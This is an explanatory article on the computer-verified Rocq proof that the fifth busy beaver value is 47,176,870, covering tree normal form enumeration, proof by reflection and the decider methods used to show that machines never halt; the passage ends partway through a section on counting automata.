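# What the machine-checked proof of BB(5) and similar collaborative projects teach about AI-assisted verification

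## What kind of problem is BB(5), and what does a proof assistant do?

BB(5) is the fifth value of the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It is the number of steps taken by the longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually stops. In 2024 the bbchallenge collaboration, an online group of mostly amateur researchers, proved that this number is 47,176,870, and a computer program checked the whole proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes BB(5) as the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years.

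A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a tape of cells that is endless in both directions and a head that stands on one cell at a time. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a blank tape holds only 0s. The machine is always in one of a few states, labelled A, B, C and so on. At each step, a fixed table uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, which way to move one cell, and which state comes next. Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) covers variants in which the head may stand still or the tape ends on one side, and such changes can alter the busy beaver values. The values in this field follow Radó's conventions, with small, harmless adjustments.

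The two-state machine 1RB1LB_1LA1RZ is small enough to run by hand. The part before the underscore gives the instructions for state A, and the part after it gives those for state B. In each part, the first three characters apply when the head reads 0 and the last three when it reads 1. 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B", and Z means "halt". The machine starts in state A on cell 0 of a blank tape.

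| Step | State and symbol read | Action | Cells −2 to 1 afterwards | Head now on cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | write 1, right, go to B | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B reads 0 | write 1, left, go to A | 0 0 1 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A reads 1 | write 1, left, go to B | 0 0 1 1 | −1 |
| 4 | B reads 0 | write 1, left, go to A | 0 1 1 1 | −2 |
| 5 | A reads 0 | write 1, right, go to B | 1 1 1 1 | −1 |
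| 6 | B reads 1 | write 1, right, halt | 1 1 1 1 | 0 |

BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols makes from a blank tape, counting the halting step. The run above therefore proves that BB(2) is at least 6. (Blanchard and colleagues write S(n) instead, because BB(n) used to mean the largest number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on the tape.)

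Proving that BB(2) is exactly 6 requires showing that no other two-state machine runs longer before halting. Each machine's table has four entries, and each entry can be filled in eight ways or left undefined, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 tables. Most of them duplicate another machine or cannot affect the answer, so BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2)* considers only 41. Of these, 15 halt, all within six steps, and 26 never halt. Finding BB(2) is therefore an enumeration problem, which is solved by listing a finite set of cases and deciding every one.

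Radó proved by hand that BB(1) = 1 and BB(2) = 6. With Shen Lin he then proved that BB(3) = 21, and in 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107. BB(5) = 47,176,870 is the last value anyone has proved.

### Why there is no formula, and why single values are still within reach

No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could determine whether any n-state machine halts from a blank tape by computing BB(n) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

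A direct construction also shows that no machine E can turn every row of n 1s into a row of BB(n) 1s. Suppose E exists, and let k be the total number of states in a chain of three machines: one that doubles a row of 1s, then E, then one that erases a row. Putting a k-state machine that writes k 1s on a blank tape in front of this chain gives a machine with 2k states. It writes k 1s, doubles them to 2k, replaces those with BB(2k) 1s, erases them and halts. The erasing alone takes at least BB(2k) steps, so the whole run takes more than BB(2k) steps, which contradicts the definition of BB(2k).

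This rules out any single method that works for all n. For any particular n, the list of machines is finite, and people can look for a different argument for each machine, though they may not find one. Blanchard and colleagues point to a 25-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture, the statement that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The machine goes through the even numbers and halts at the first counterexample, so proving the value of BB(25) would require settling the conjecture.

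At some number of states the task becomes impossible, at least with the usual tools. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If ZF could prove the value of BB(748), it could also prove that this machine runs past that number of steps and so never halts. ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. Nobody knew in advance whether the task would already be impossible for five states.

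### Halting is easy to confirm, running forever is not

Running a machine can prove that it halts, if it halts soon enough. In September 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, so BB(5) is at least that large. A modern computer can easily run that many steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(5)*, they did not claim that no other machine runs longer. They had reason to be cautious, because the record had risen from 134,467 steps in 1982 to 2,133,492 in 1984. In 2020, after three decades without a new champion, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that theirs was the winner, but the lack of a new champion did not prove it.

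Proving that a machine never halts takes an argument, because however long we run it, it might still halt on the next step. A simple example is 1RB0RB_0LA---, one of the 26 non-halting machines on the two-state list (the dashes mark an undefined entry, where the machine would halt). Starting from a blank tape, it writes a 1 and moves right, moves back left, erases the 1 and moves right, and moves left again. After these four steps the tape is blank, the head is on its starting cell and the state is A, exactly as at the start. The table determines each step, so the machine repeats the same four steps forever.

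Few machines return to their starting point so neatly. Some repeat a pattern while drifting along the tape, and others behave like counters whose numbers keep growing, so they never return to the same situation. The BB(5) proof had to cover 181,385,789 machines, of which 133,005,895 never halt.

An enumeration proof cannot have any gaps. If the list omits a machine that halts after 50 million steps, or wrongly records it as running forever, the stated value of BB(5) is false. Not every wrong verdict would change the value, but nobody can tell which ones would until someone corrects them. An error rate of one in a million, excellent in most kinds of work, would leave about 180 wrong verdicts here.

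The smaller cases already showed this to a lesser degree. Lin and Radó first guessed, wrongly, that BB(3) was 18. They then guessed 21 and ran 82,944 three-state machines for up to 21 steps. Of these, 26,073 halted, and they had to show that the rest never would. Brady's proof for four states ended with a group of machines whose behaviour he studied on long printouts. In the passage that Blanchard and colleagues quote from his paper, he says only that he had satisfied himself that they would all run forever. He was right, and the BB(5) project has since confirmed his value by computer. But a reader in 1983 who wanted to check those verdicts would have had to redo much of the work.

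### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language precise enough for a program to check every step. The BB(5) proof uses Rocq, which was named Coq until 2025. The proof is still called Coq-BB5.

To prove in Rocq that 4 is even, we first define "even" with two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. The proof starts from the first rule and applies the second twice. Written out in full, it is an expression made of these rules, called a proof term. In Rocq, the statement "4 is even" is a type, roughly as "integer" is the type of 7 in a programming language, and the term is a proof if it has that type. The part of Rocq that checks this is called the kernel.

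Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. Users enter tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece, sometimes after an elaborate search. Tactics can have bugs, but according to the *Introduction and Contents* page of the Rocq Prover reference manual, a buggy tactic cannot bring an incorrect proof into the system, because the kernel checks the finished term. In *QED at Large*, a survey of the field, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. It requires the assistant to produce proof objects that a small kernel can verify. They cite a 2003 effort that reduced a checker for proofs about machine code to fewer than 2,700 lines. Users then have to trust a compact kernel instead of a large and changing body of software, though the kernel itself must be correct.

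The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the definition of "even", or of a Turing machine, is the one people have in mind.

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If an axiom contradicts the rest of the system, any statement becomes provable, including false ones. Rocq can therefore print the axioms a theorem depends on. For Coq-BB5 it prints one, functional extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results on every input. Mathematicians widely accept this axiom, and Blanchard and colleagues note that they could have avoided it with a more complicated proof.

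A certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the search that led to it. For the looping machine above, the number 4 is a certificate because a checker can run the machine for four steps and compare the result with the start. The check is the same whether the number came from a lucky guess or a week of computing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) also treat the proof term as a certificate, which a person, a tactic or an AI may have produced and which the kernel then checks.

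Coq-BB5 contains 40 certificates of a more demanding kind. Each describes a set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, head position and tape contents. The set contains the starting configuration and no halting one, and no step leads out of it, so the machine never halts. Finding the set may take a long search, but Rocq only has to check those three properties.

### Proof by reflection

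Proofs that spell out every step become slow to build and check as the cases grow. A blog post by gmalecha, *computational reflection primer*, measures this with the evenness example. A proof that 2,048 is even uses the plus-two rule 1,024 times, and Rocq took 2.92 seconds to build it and 2.71 seconds to check it. For 4,096, the times rose to 11.98 and 16.01 seconds, so doubling the number increased both at least fourfold. At that rate, a proof about 181 million Turing machines, many of which run for thousands of steps, would be infeasible.

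Proof by reflection avoids writing the steps out. The user writes an ordinary program inside Rocq, here one that takes a number, keeps subtracting 2, and returns "true" if it reaches 0 and "false" if it reaches 1. Then the user proves the soundness theorem, which states that for every n, if the program returns "true", n is even. To show that 2,048 is even, the user only has to apply the theorem and let Rocq run the program. Rocq's logic treats an expression as equal to its computed result, so the proof doesn't need to record the individual steps. Building this proof took 0.03 seconds, and checking it took 0.07 seconds.

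Reflection differs from simply trusting a program's output because of the order of these steps. If an ordinary program prints "true" 181 million times, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the program has bugs. With reflection, a bug that produced a wrong "true" would have made the soundness theorem false, and the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it. The result still depends on trusting Rocq itself, including the part that runs the program. Ringer and colleagues trace the method's use in modern proof assistants to the 1990s, and the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem also relies on it.

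Almost every verdict in Coq-BB5 is reached this way. The programs are deciders. Each takes a Turing machine and answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" in finite time. Deciders can exist even though the halting problem has no general solution, because they are always allowed to answer "unknown", which proves nothing. The soundness theorem for a decider is that its other two answers are always correct. Rocq then runs the deciders on the machines. It also runs the program that generates the list of machines, and the proof includes a theorem that this program is correct.

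Computation on this scale needs a fast engine. Rocq Prover offers two. One translates programs into bytecode (simple instructions for a software interpreter), and the other compiles them to run directly on the processor. mxdys reports in *Coq-BB5*, the proof's public repository, that the complete check takes about three hours with bytecode and about 45 minutes with compiled code, using 13 processor cores and about 4 gigabytes of memory.

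## How did the proof make sure that no machine was left out?

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either holds one of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions and five next states) or is undefined, which means "halt". That makes 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible tables. Coq-BB5 proves a statement about all of them by examining 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 tables.

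The proof covers every machine by using tree normal form, a way of building instruction tables. The method starts from an empty table and adds an instruction only when a running machine reaches a step that the table doesn't cover. Allen Brady introduced it in his 1964 doctoral thesis, according to bbchallenge's *Tree Normal Form*.

### Growing the tree

Most of the 16.7 trillion tables are redundant, many because they differ only in entries that the machine never uses. For example, if state A, on reading 0, writes 0, moves right and stays in A (0RA for short), the machine moves right forever on a blank tape and never uses its other nine entries. There are 21^9 ways to fill those nine, about 794 billion, and the machine behaves the same way in every case.

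Swapping the names of states B to E throughout a table creates further copies, because the new machine does exactly the same thing. A keeps its name because the machine starts there. The other four names can be ordered in 24 ways, so the same machine can appear as up to 24 different tables.

Tree normal form avoids both kinds of redundancy. We run the empty table on a blank tape until it needs a missing entry, which happens at once. Then we make one copy of the machine for each way of filling that entry. These copies are the machine's children, and we run each of them until it needs a missing entry in turn. The two-state champion from the previous section appears after three such fillings:

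| Machine | Missing entry it reaches | At step | Instruction added on this branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `------_------` | A reading 0 | 1 | 1RB |
| `1RB---_------` | B reading 0 | 2 | 1LA |
| `1RB---_1LA---` | A reading 1 | 3 | 1LB |
| `1RB1LB_1LA---` | B reading 1 | 6 | none |

The enumeration ends the branch there, without filling the last entry, because a machine with no undefined entries can never halt.

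Two rules keep renamed and mirrored copies of machines out of the tree. A new instruction may lead only to a state the machine has already visited or to the state with the next unused letter. The first instruction must move right, because a machine that starts by moving left has a mirror image that takes the same number of steps.

With five states, the naming rule cuts the 20 possible first instructions to eight, since the next state can only be A or B. The mirror rule then leaves only 0RA, 1RA, 0RB and 1RB. The machines with 0RA and 1RA move right forever in state A, so their branches end immediately. The other two halt because they reach state B on a 0, where no instruction is defined. Each of them has 12 children, one for each combination of two symbols, two directions and the states A, B and C. Once all five states are in use, a halting machine that still has at least two undefined entries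 has 20 children.

The two-state tree has the same four machines at its first level, and it is small enough to work out completely by hand:

| Entries filled | Machines | Halt | Never halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Total | 61 | 19 | 42 |

Every halting machine in the first three rows has four or eight children, and adding up these children gives the size of the next row. The 41 two-state machines mentioned in the previous section make up the branch that begins with 1RB. The other 20 are the empty table, the two machines that move right forever, and the 17 machines in the 0RB branch.

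The tree is sufficient because every halting five-state table takes exactly as many steps as some halting machine in it. To show this for a given table, we first mirror it if its first move is to the left, then rename its states in the order in which it visits them. Neither change affects the number of steps. We then follow the table down the tree from the root. Whenever the machine in the tree halts at a missing entry, we check that entry in our table. If our table has no instruction there, it halts at the same step. If it has one, we move to the child with that instruction, unless that was the last undefined entry, in which case our table can never halt. If we reach a machine in the tree that never halts, our table runs forever in the same way, whatever its unused entries contain.

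Blanchard and colleagues give these counts for two to five states:

| States | Possible tables | Machines in the tree | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 | 3,645 | 1,772 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 | 609,216 | 249,693 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The reduction in the number of machines to check grows from a factor of about 107 with two states to nearly 92,000 with five. With five states, renaming accounts for a factor of at most 24 and mirroring for at most 2. Most of the rest comes from leaving undefined the table entries that runs never reach, and some comes from leaving out the tables that have no undefined entry.

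The tree could have been smaller still. A machine that begins with 0RB leaves the tape blank after its first step, so starting it in state B gives the same run with one step fewer. Marxen and Buntrock used this shortcut in 1989 to search only the 1RB branch, which has 126,891,605 machines. It also works for proving BB(5), but someone then has to check whether any machine close to the record gains a few steps when it starts in a different state. Blanchard and colleagues left the shortcut out of the enumeration for simplicity, which added about 54 million machines. The additional machines take computing time, but every extra rule for skipping machines needs its own proof that it skips nothing important. For the same reason, their proof for machines with two states and four symbols keeps copies that differ only in the names of the symbols.

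### Why the list could not come first

One program cannot write out the whole list of machines for other programs to decide afterwards, because a machine has children only if it halts, and which children it has depends on the missing entry it reaches. The enumeration therefore needs a verdict on each machine before continuing below it. If the machine halts, its children join the tree. If it never halts, its branch ends. If the verdict is "unknown", the machine becomes a holdout, and nobody can say whether the tree continues below it.

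For this reason, nobody could know the count of 181,385,789 before the proof was finished. Blanchard and colleagues note that finding the exact count is as hard as computing BB(5). In practice, according to bbchallenge, researchers first expand the tree as far as they can and extend it later if a holdout turns out to halt.

A wrong verdict can also exclude more machines in a tree than in a list. If a faulty program reported that the first-level machine 1RB never halts, all 126,891,605 machines in that branch would be left out, including the champion.

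The bbchallenge project originally worked from a list of machines made in advance by a program that its founder, Tristan Stérin, describes in *bbchallenge seed db* (Stérin, 2021). The program essentially followed Marxen and Buntrock's enumeration. Stérin set it to stop simulating any machine that ran for 47,176,870 steps or visited more than 12,289 tape cells, the number that the champion visits. This left 88,664,064 machines undecided, and the volunteers set out to prove that none of them halts.

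Those two limits were fairly safe. A machine that passed a limit but would have halted later stayed on the list, so anyone who studied it closely enough would discover the mistake and the missing branch below it. The program's pruning rules were riskier because they removed machines and all their descendants without recording them. One rule skipped machines with an instruction that steps to a neighbouring cell and comes straight back without changing anything.

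In the forum thread *Number of 5-state machines*, Shawn Ligocki, another busy beaver researcher, reported that his own program had found 126,891,605 machines, while the project's website listed 125,479,989. The two programs' counts of halting machines also differed by about 250,000. Stérin replied that pruning might explain the gap, since the rules had cut off the branches below 944,579 machines, but that a machine beyond the cell limit might explain it too. Ligocki then compared the two lists of undecided machines and found that his contained every machine on Stérin's. Most of the extra ones seemed to fit the pruning rules or to use four states or fewer. Stérin had dismissed machines of the latter kind once they had run for 108 steps, because BB(4) was known to be 107. Stérin was relieved, but wrote that the pruning had perhaps been "a bit dangerous", because a bug in such subtle rules would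 have compromised the list.

The comparison was good evidence that the list was complete, but not proof, since "most" and "seemed" allow for a machine that neither researcher had thought about. A formal proof that started from this list would have shown only that BB(5) is 47,176,870 if the list leaves out nothing that matters. Before Coq-BB5, that was the best the community hoped for. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the consensus was that verifying the enumeration would be very hard work and that running it inside a proof assistant would take too much computing.

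### Running the enumeration inside Rocq

Coq-BB5 removes the condition by building the tree inside the proof. Its enumeration program keeps a search queue of machines still to process, which initially holds only the empty table. The program takes a machine from the queue and runs the deciders on it. If they prove that the machine never halts, the program discards it. If the machine halts, the proof checks that it does so within 47,176,870 steps, and the program adds its children to the queue. The program can work depth-first, finishing one branch before starting the next, so it never has to hold the whole tree in memory.

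The aim is to empty the queue. An empty queue proves the result only if the program never drops a machine that matters, and the lemma `SearchQueue_upd_spec` guarantees that it doesn't. The lemma puts the argument about following a table down the tree into a form that Rocq can check, and it ensures that the machines in the tree are enough to determine the busy beaver value. If a programmer had forgotten to generate children that move left, the queue might still have become empty, but nobody could have proved the lemma.

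Together, the lemma and the empty queue show that no five-state machine halts after more than 47,176,870 steps. A separate lemma about the champion's run gives the matching lower bound. The statement of the final theorem covers all five-state machines and doesn't refer to a tree or a list.

The first version of the proof took about 13 hours to compile, which in Rocq includes checking it. Stérin's *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* gives this time for a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip, using Rocq's bytecode engine and no parallel computing. Yannick Forster, a Rocq expert who also reviewed the proof, then made it compile much faster, according to Stérin's talk slides, *Coq proof of the 5th Busy Beaver value*.

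The branches of the tree are independent, so Forster put each of the 12 children of the first-level machine 1RB in its own file, which lets a computer check them at the same time. This cut the compile time on 13 cores to the three hours already mentioned. It did not fall to one hour, presumably because the branches differ in size and the check finishes only when the slowest file does. Compiled code then cut the time to 45 minutes. Splitting the tree into more files would reduce it further, given enough cores and memory. In 2025, bbchallenge contributors used code by mxdys to divide an enumeration of seven-state machines into a million subtasks.

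Even the original 13 hours is less time than earlier, unverified enumerations needed. Marxen and Buntrock's search took about ten days on the computers of 1989. Stérin estimated in the forum thread that regenerating his full list of enumerated machines would take 30 hours on four computers. His program was probably slower mainly because it had no deciders, so it had to run tens of millions of looping machines until they reached one of its limits. Coq-BB5 can dismiss most of those machines after a short run. Combining enumeration with deciding makes the proof harder to organise, but it saves a lot of computation.

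Vigouroux (2024) gives a second formal verification of the method in *Formal verification of TNF enumeration*, using Lean, a different proof assistant.

The complete list of five-state machines now comes from the proof itself. Rocq can translate the programs inside a proof into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Members of the project did this with Coq-BB5, added commands to print the results, and published all 181,385,789 machines with their verdicts and the method that settled each one. A printing error could introduce mistakes into this file but could not affect the theorem, which does not use it.

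To find an arbitrary five-state machine in the published list, we first rename its states in the order in which it visits them. This requires running the machine for at most 21 steps. As long as a machine has used only three states, its first step into a fourth is like the halting step of a three-state machine, so it must come within BB(3) = 21 steps or not at all. Once four states have appeared, only one name remains for the fifth. We then blank out the entries that the machine never uses, which we can identify by running it for at most 47,176,870 steps, the limit given by the theorem itself.

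## How can a program prove that a machine never stops?

Most of the 133 million five-state machines that never halt run in simple loops. For nearly all the others, Coq-BB5 uses the argument behind its 40 certificates, which needs a set C of configurations with three properties:

1. C contains the starting configuration.
2. From any configuration in C, the machine's next step leads to a configuration that is also in C.
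3. C contains no halting configuration.

The machine starts in C by the first property and stays in C by the second. By the third, it never reaches a halting configuration, so it runs forever.

C is called a closed set, and programmers call the same idea an invariant. Blanchard and colleagues credit Marxen and Buntrock with applying it to Turing machines.

The two-state machine 1RB---_0RA--- is a small example. In state A on a 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes to B. In state B on a 0, it writes 0, moves right and goes to A. Both entries for reading a 1 are undefined, so the machine halts if it reads one. Let C be the set of all configurations in which the cell under the head and every cell to its right hold 0. The starting configuration is in C because the tape is blank. From any configuration in C, the head reads a 0 and moves right. The cell it reaches and every cell beyond that still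 hold 0, so the new configuration is also in C. The machine therefore never reads a 1 and never halts.

The definition of C ignores the cells to the left of the head, which makes C easy to describe. The machine leaves the pattern 101010 behind it, but C also contains configurations with 111 or anything else there. The proof is still valid because the three properties hold for these extra configurations too.

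Every machine that never halts has at least one closed set, the set of configurations it visits. That set is useless for a proof, because showing that it contains no halting configuration is the original problem. A useful closed set is larger but simple enough for a program to check the three properties in finite time. BusyBeaverWiki's *Closed Tape Language* describes the approach as sorting infinitely many configurations into finitely many classes. If the classes are too coarse, one of them will contain a halting configuration and the proof will fail. The methods in Coq-BB5 differ mainly in which details of the tape they keep.

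| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram closed position sets | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated word lists | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata reduction | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted finite automata reduction | 17 | 0 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to another machine | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

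Loop detection settles 175,373,810 machines, nearly 97% of the total, because a program that runs a machine to look for a loop also detects when the machine halts. The 183 machines in the simulation row, which include the champion, are the only halting machines that run for more than 4,100 steps. The 13 individual proofs are for the sporadic machines, which none of the general methods could settle.

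The 24 machines in the reduction row begin by writing only 0s. Coq-BB5 handles them with the shortcut that its enumeration leaves out, reusing the proof for the matching machine in the 1RB branch. A separate lemma shows that this is valid.

### Loops

The loop decider runs a machine for a fixed number of steps and records the state and symbol read at each step. Blanchard and colleagues call this record a transcript. For the small machine above, the transcript is A0 B0 A0 B0 and so on. The decider looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row at the end of the transcript.

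A repeated sequence does not by itself prove that a machine never stops. A machine that walks left over a row of 1s in state A produces A1 A1 A1, but it may do something new when the row ends. The decider therefore also compares the head's positions at the start of the two repetitions. If they are the same, the machine is a cycler, which goes through the same configurations forever, as the four-step machine 1RB0RB_0LA--- does. If each position is the farthest right the head has been up to that moment, or each is the farthest left, the machine is a translated cycler, which repeats a pattern while moving along the tape. The small machine above is a translated cycler because it reaches a new cell at every step. If neither condition holds, the decider moves the start of both repetitions back by one step and tries again.

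These conditions are enough because they guarantee that the machine keeps repeating. Its next instruction depends only on its state and the symbol under the head, and both are the same after the second repetition as after the first. The state is the same because both repetitions ended with the same instruction. If the machine wrote the symbol during the second repetition, it wrote the same symbol at the corresponding point in the first. Otherwise, the head is on a cell beyond its earlier record, where the tape is still blank, and the corresponding cell was blank after the first repetition too. The third repetition therefore starts like the second, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

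Older programs compared stretches of tape instead. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes one that waits until the head sets two distance records on the same side in the same state. It measures how far back the head travelled between the records, then checks that the tape is the same over that distance behind each one. The transcript method, which first appeared in Coq-BB5, needs only the history of the head.

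Loop detection finds a machine's exact behaviour, but it works only if both repetitions fit within the step limit. With a limit of 130 steps, it settles 175,318,263 machines. Raising the limit to 4,100 settles another 55,545, and raising it to 1,050,000 settles two more. No practical limit would catch all the loops, since one of the sporadic machines starts looping only after more than 10^51 steps.

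Many other machines never loop. Bouncers run back and forth across a pattern that keeps growing, and counters write ever larger numbers on the tape. After loop detection, 6,011,796 machines that never halt still need a proof.

### Short windows of tape

The n-gram method keeps a small window around the head, consisting of the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and n cells on each side. For the rest of the tape, it keeps only two collections of n-cell strings, called n-grams, that may occur there, one for each side.

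Blanchard and colleagues give an example with n = 3. In the window `011 (B0) 100`, the machine is in state B and reads a 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. Suppose its instruction is to write 1, move right and go to state C. The decider first adds 011 to the strings seen on the left. The window then moves one cell right and becomes `111 (C1) 00?`, where the question mark is a cell outside the old window. To fill it, the decider looks for strings already seen on the right that start with 00. If it finds 000 and 001, it adds two windows, `111 (C1) 000` and `111 (C1) 001`, and later follows both.

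The program continues until it reaches an undefined entry or has no more windows to add. With n = 3 and five states, only 640 windows are possible, so the program must eventually stop. Whenever it records a new string, it returns to the earlier windows, because that string may fill one of their missing cells in a new way. If it runs out of new windows without reaching an undefined entry, the windows and strings together describe a closed set.

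For the small machine above, n = 1 is enough. The first window is `0 (A0) 0`, and the only string recorded on the right is 0. The machine writes 1 and moves right, which gives `1 (B0) 0`. It then writes 0 and moves right, which gives `0 (A0) 0` again. There are no other windows to check, and neither of these leads to an undefined entry, so the machine never halts. The decider has found essentially the set C from the start of this section, since it allows only the string 0 to the right of the head.

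The method records which short strings occur on each side, but not where they occur or which ones occur together. In the example with n = 3, the real machine might never have 001 to its right at that moment, because that string appears only elsewhere on the tape. The decider still has to follow that window, and if it reaches an undefined entry by doing so, it answers "unknown", even if the real machine never reaches that entry.

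A longer window can remove such false alarms, and so can extra information on the tape. In one variant, each cell carries a short history of the states in which the head visited it and the symbols it read there. For example, if histories cover two visits, a cell might hold 1 with the history "A read 0, B read 1", latest visit first. If the machine then reads that 1 in state C and writes 0, the cell holds 0 with the history "C read 1, A read 0". Two cells that both hold 0 now count as different symbols if their histories differ. The history doesn't affect which instruction the machine follows, so a proof that the annotated machine never halts also applies to the original.

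A second variant lists the distinct pairs of state and symbol seen at a cell, with the most recent first. With five states and two symbols, the list has at most ten entries.

This simple method is surprisingly strong. Windows with one cell on each side settled 3,291,498 machines. In total, the settings used in Coq-BB5 settled 5,117,867 machines without any history, 887,093 with a fixed-length history and 182 with the list of most recent visits. That left only 6,654 non-halting machines unsettled.

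The idea goes back to a program of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal that Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published in 2003. savask's *The closed position set decider, reverse-engineered from Skelet's program* explains how it works. Skelet's version divides the tape into fixed segments and records which segments can be neighbours. When a window of four-cell segments moves onto unknown tape, the program tries only the recorded neighbours instead of all 16 possible segments. savask noted that larger segments do not always make the method more powerful. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *NGram CPS*, Nathan Fenner introduced the simpler n-gram version in February 2023, and mxdys improved it in Rocq in April 2024.

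### Repeated blocks

Many of the remaining machines build long rows of identical blocks. The repeated word list method cuts the tape into blocks of a fixed length and keeps their order, but counts repetitions only up to a threshold. Suppose the tape to the right of the head reads 11 11 01 01 01 11 11 11 11, followed by 0s. With blocks of length two and a threshold of three, the method records two blocks of 11, then "three or more" blocks of 01, then "three or more" blocks of 11.

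The decider runs the machine on one block at a time. When the head enters a row of three or more blocks, the decider splits off the first block. That leaves either exactly two blocks or at least three, and the decider follows both possibilities. Each description of the tape becomes a node in a graph, with arrows to the descriptions that can follow it. If the graph stops growing and contains no halting configuration, its nodes describe a closed set.

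Among the machines that Coq-BB5 settles this way, the smallest graph has 42 nodes and the largest has 143,181. The average is 845.

The method cannot compare the lengths of two long rows because it records both as "three or more". It therefore cannot prove that a machine runs forever if the machine avoids halting only because two rows always have the same length. It also fails on tapes that do not consist of a few long rows. If the list of different blocks keeps getting longer, the graph keeps growing until the decider reaches its limit.

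### Finite automata

N-grams and word lists each look for closed sets of a particular shape, while finite automata reduction works with any closed set that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols from left to right, moves between a fixed number of states according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. To turn a configuration into a string, we write out the part of the tape that contains all the 1s and put the letter of the machine's state just before the cell under the head. For example, the string 00A0011 describes a machine in state A with 00 to the left of the head, reading the first symbol of 0011.

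The method reverses the closed-set argument by searching for a set H that contains every halting configuration and every configuration from which one step leads into H. If the starting configuration is not in H, the machine never halts. If it did halt, we could follow the run backwards from its halting configuration, and every configuration along the way, including the first, would be in H. The configurations outside H form a closed set.

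Backward reasoning is a simpler method that also starts from the end, though Coq-BB5 does not use it. *Turing machines deciders, part I* applies it to a machine whose first 10,000 steps look very complicated. The machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state C. It can enter C only by moving left from state B, and B only by moving right from state A. But that move from A writes a 1 on the cell where C would have to read a 0. The machine therefore cannot halt after more than three steps, and running it shows that it does not halt within the first three.

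For the small machine 1RB---_0RA---, H can be all configurations with a 1 under the head or somewhere to its right. A three-state automaton recognises them:

| Automaton's state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before head | stays | stays | goes to Clear |
| Clear | stays | goes to Found | no move |
| Found | stays | stays | no move |

The automaton starts in the state Before head and accepts a configuration if it ends in the state Found. It rejects the starting configuration, written A0, because reading A0 leaves it in the state Clear. In a halting configuration, the letter A or B is followed by a 1, which takes the automaton to Found. It stays there, so it accepts the configuration.

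We still have to check that no step can lead into H from outside. The machine's A0 instruction changes A0 in the string to 1B and leaves the rest the same. The automaton can read 1B only by moving from Before head to Clear, and reading A0 also takes it from Before head to Clear. So if the automaton accepts the string after the step, it also accepts the string before the step. The check for B0, which changes to 0A, works the same way.

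The general check uses one matrix for each symbol. The matrix T_x has a 1 in row i and column j if reading x can take the automaton from state i to state j, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying matrices gives the moves for longer strings, with every nonzero entry counted as 1. Consider an instruction that applies in state f on symbol r, writes w, moves right and goes to state t. It changes fr to wt, so the check requires

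T_f T_r ≥ T_w T_t

for every entry of the two products. For a move to the left, the neighbouring symbol b also matters, because bfr changes to tbw. The check then requires T_b T_f T_r ≥ T_t T_b T_w for b = 0 and for b = 1. A few more conditions cover halting, the starting configuration and any extra 0s at the ends of the string. A program can quickly check all of these conditions, even though they cover tapes of every length.

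Finding a suitable automaton is much harder. The search in *Turing machines deciders, part I* builds only the half that reads the tape to the left of the head, because the smallest right half can then be computed from it. Even so, a left half with ten states has 20 table entries with ten possible values each, so there are 10^20 tables before duplicates are removed. The search fills in these tables one entry at a time. If a partly filled table already forces the automaton to accept the starting configuration, every completed version will too, so the search can skip them all.

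Blanchard and colleagues describe finite automata reduction as universal for closed sets that finite automata can recognise. In principle, it could therefore replace the n-gram and word list methods, but those build their sets directly instead of searching through huge numbers of automata. Coq-BB5 uses finite automata reduction for only 23 machines.

### Automata that can count

A finite automaton cannot keep an unlimited count. The standard example is the set of strings 0^n1^n, some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of 0s, say three and seven. It then processes whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts 000111, it also accepts 0000000111.

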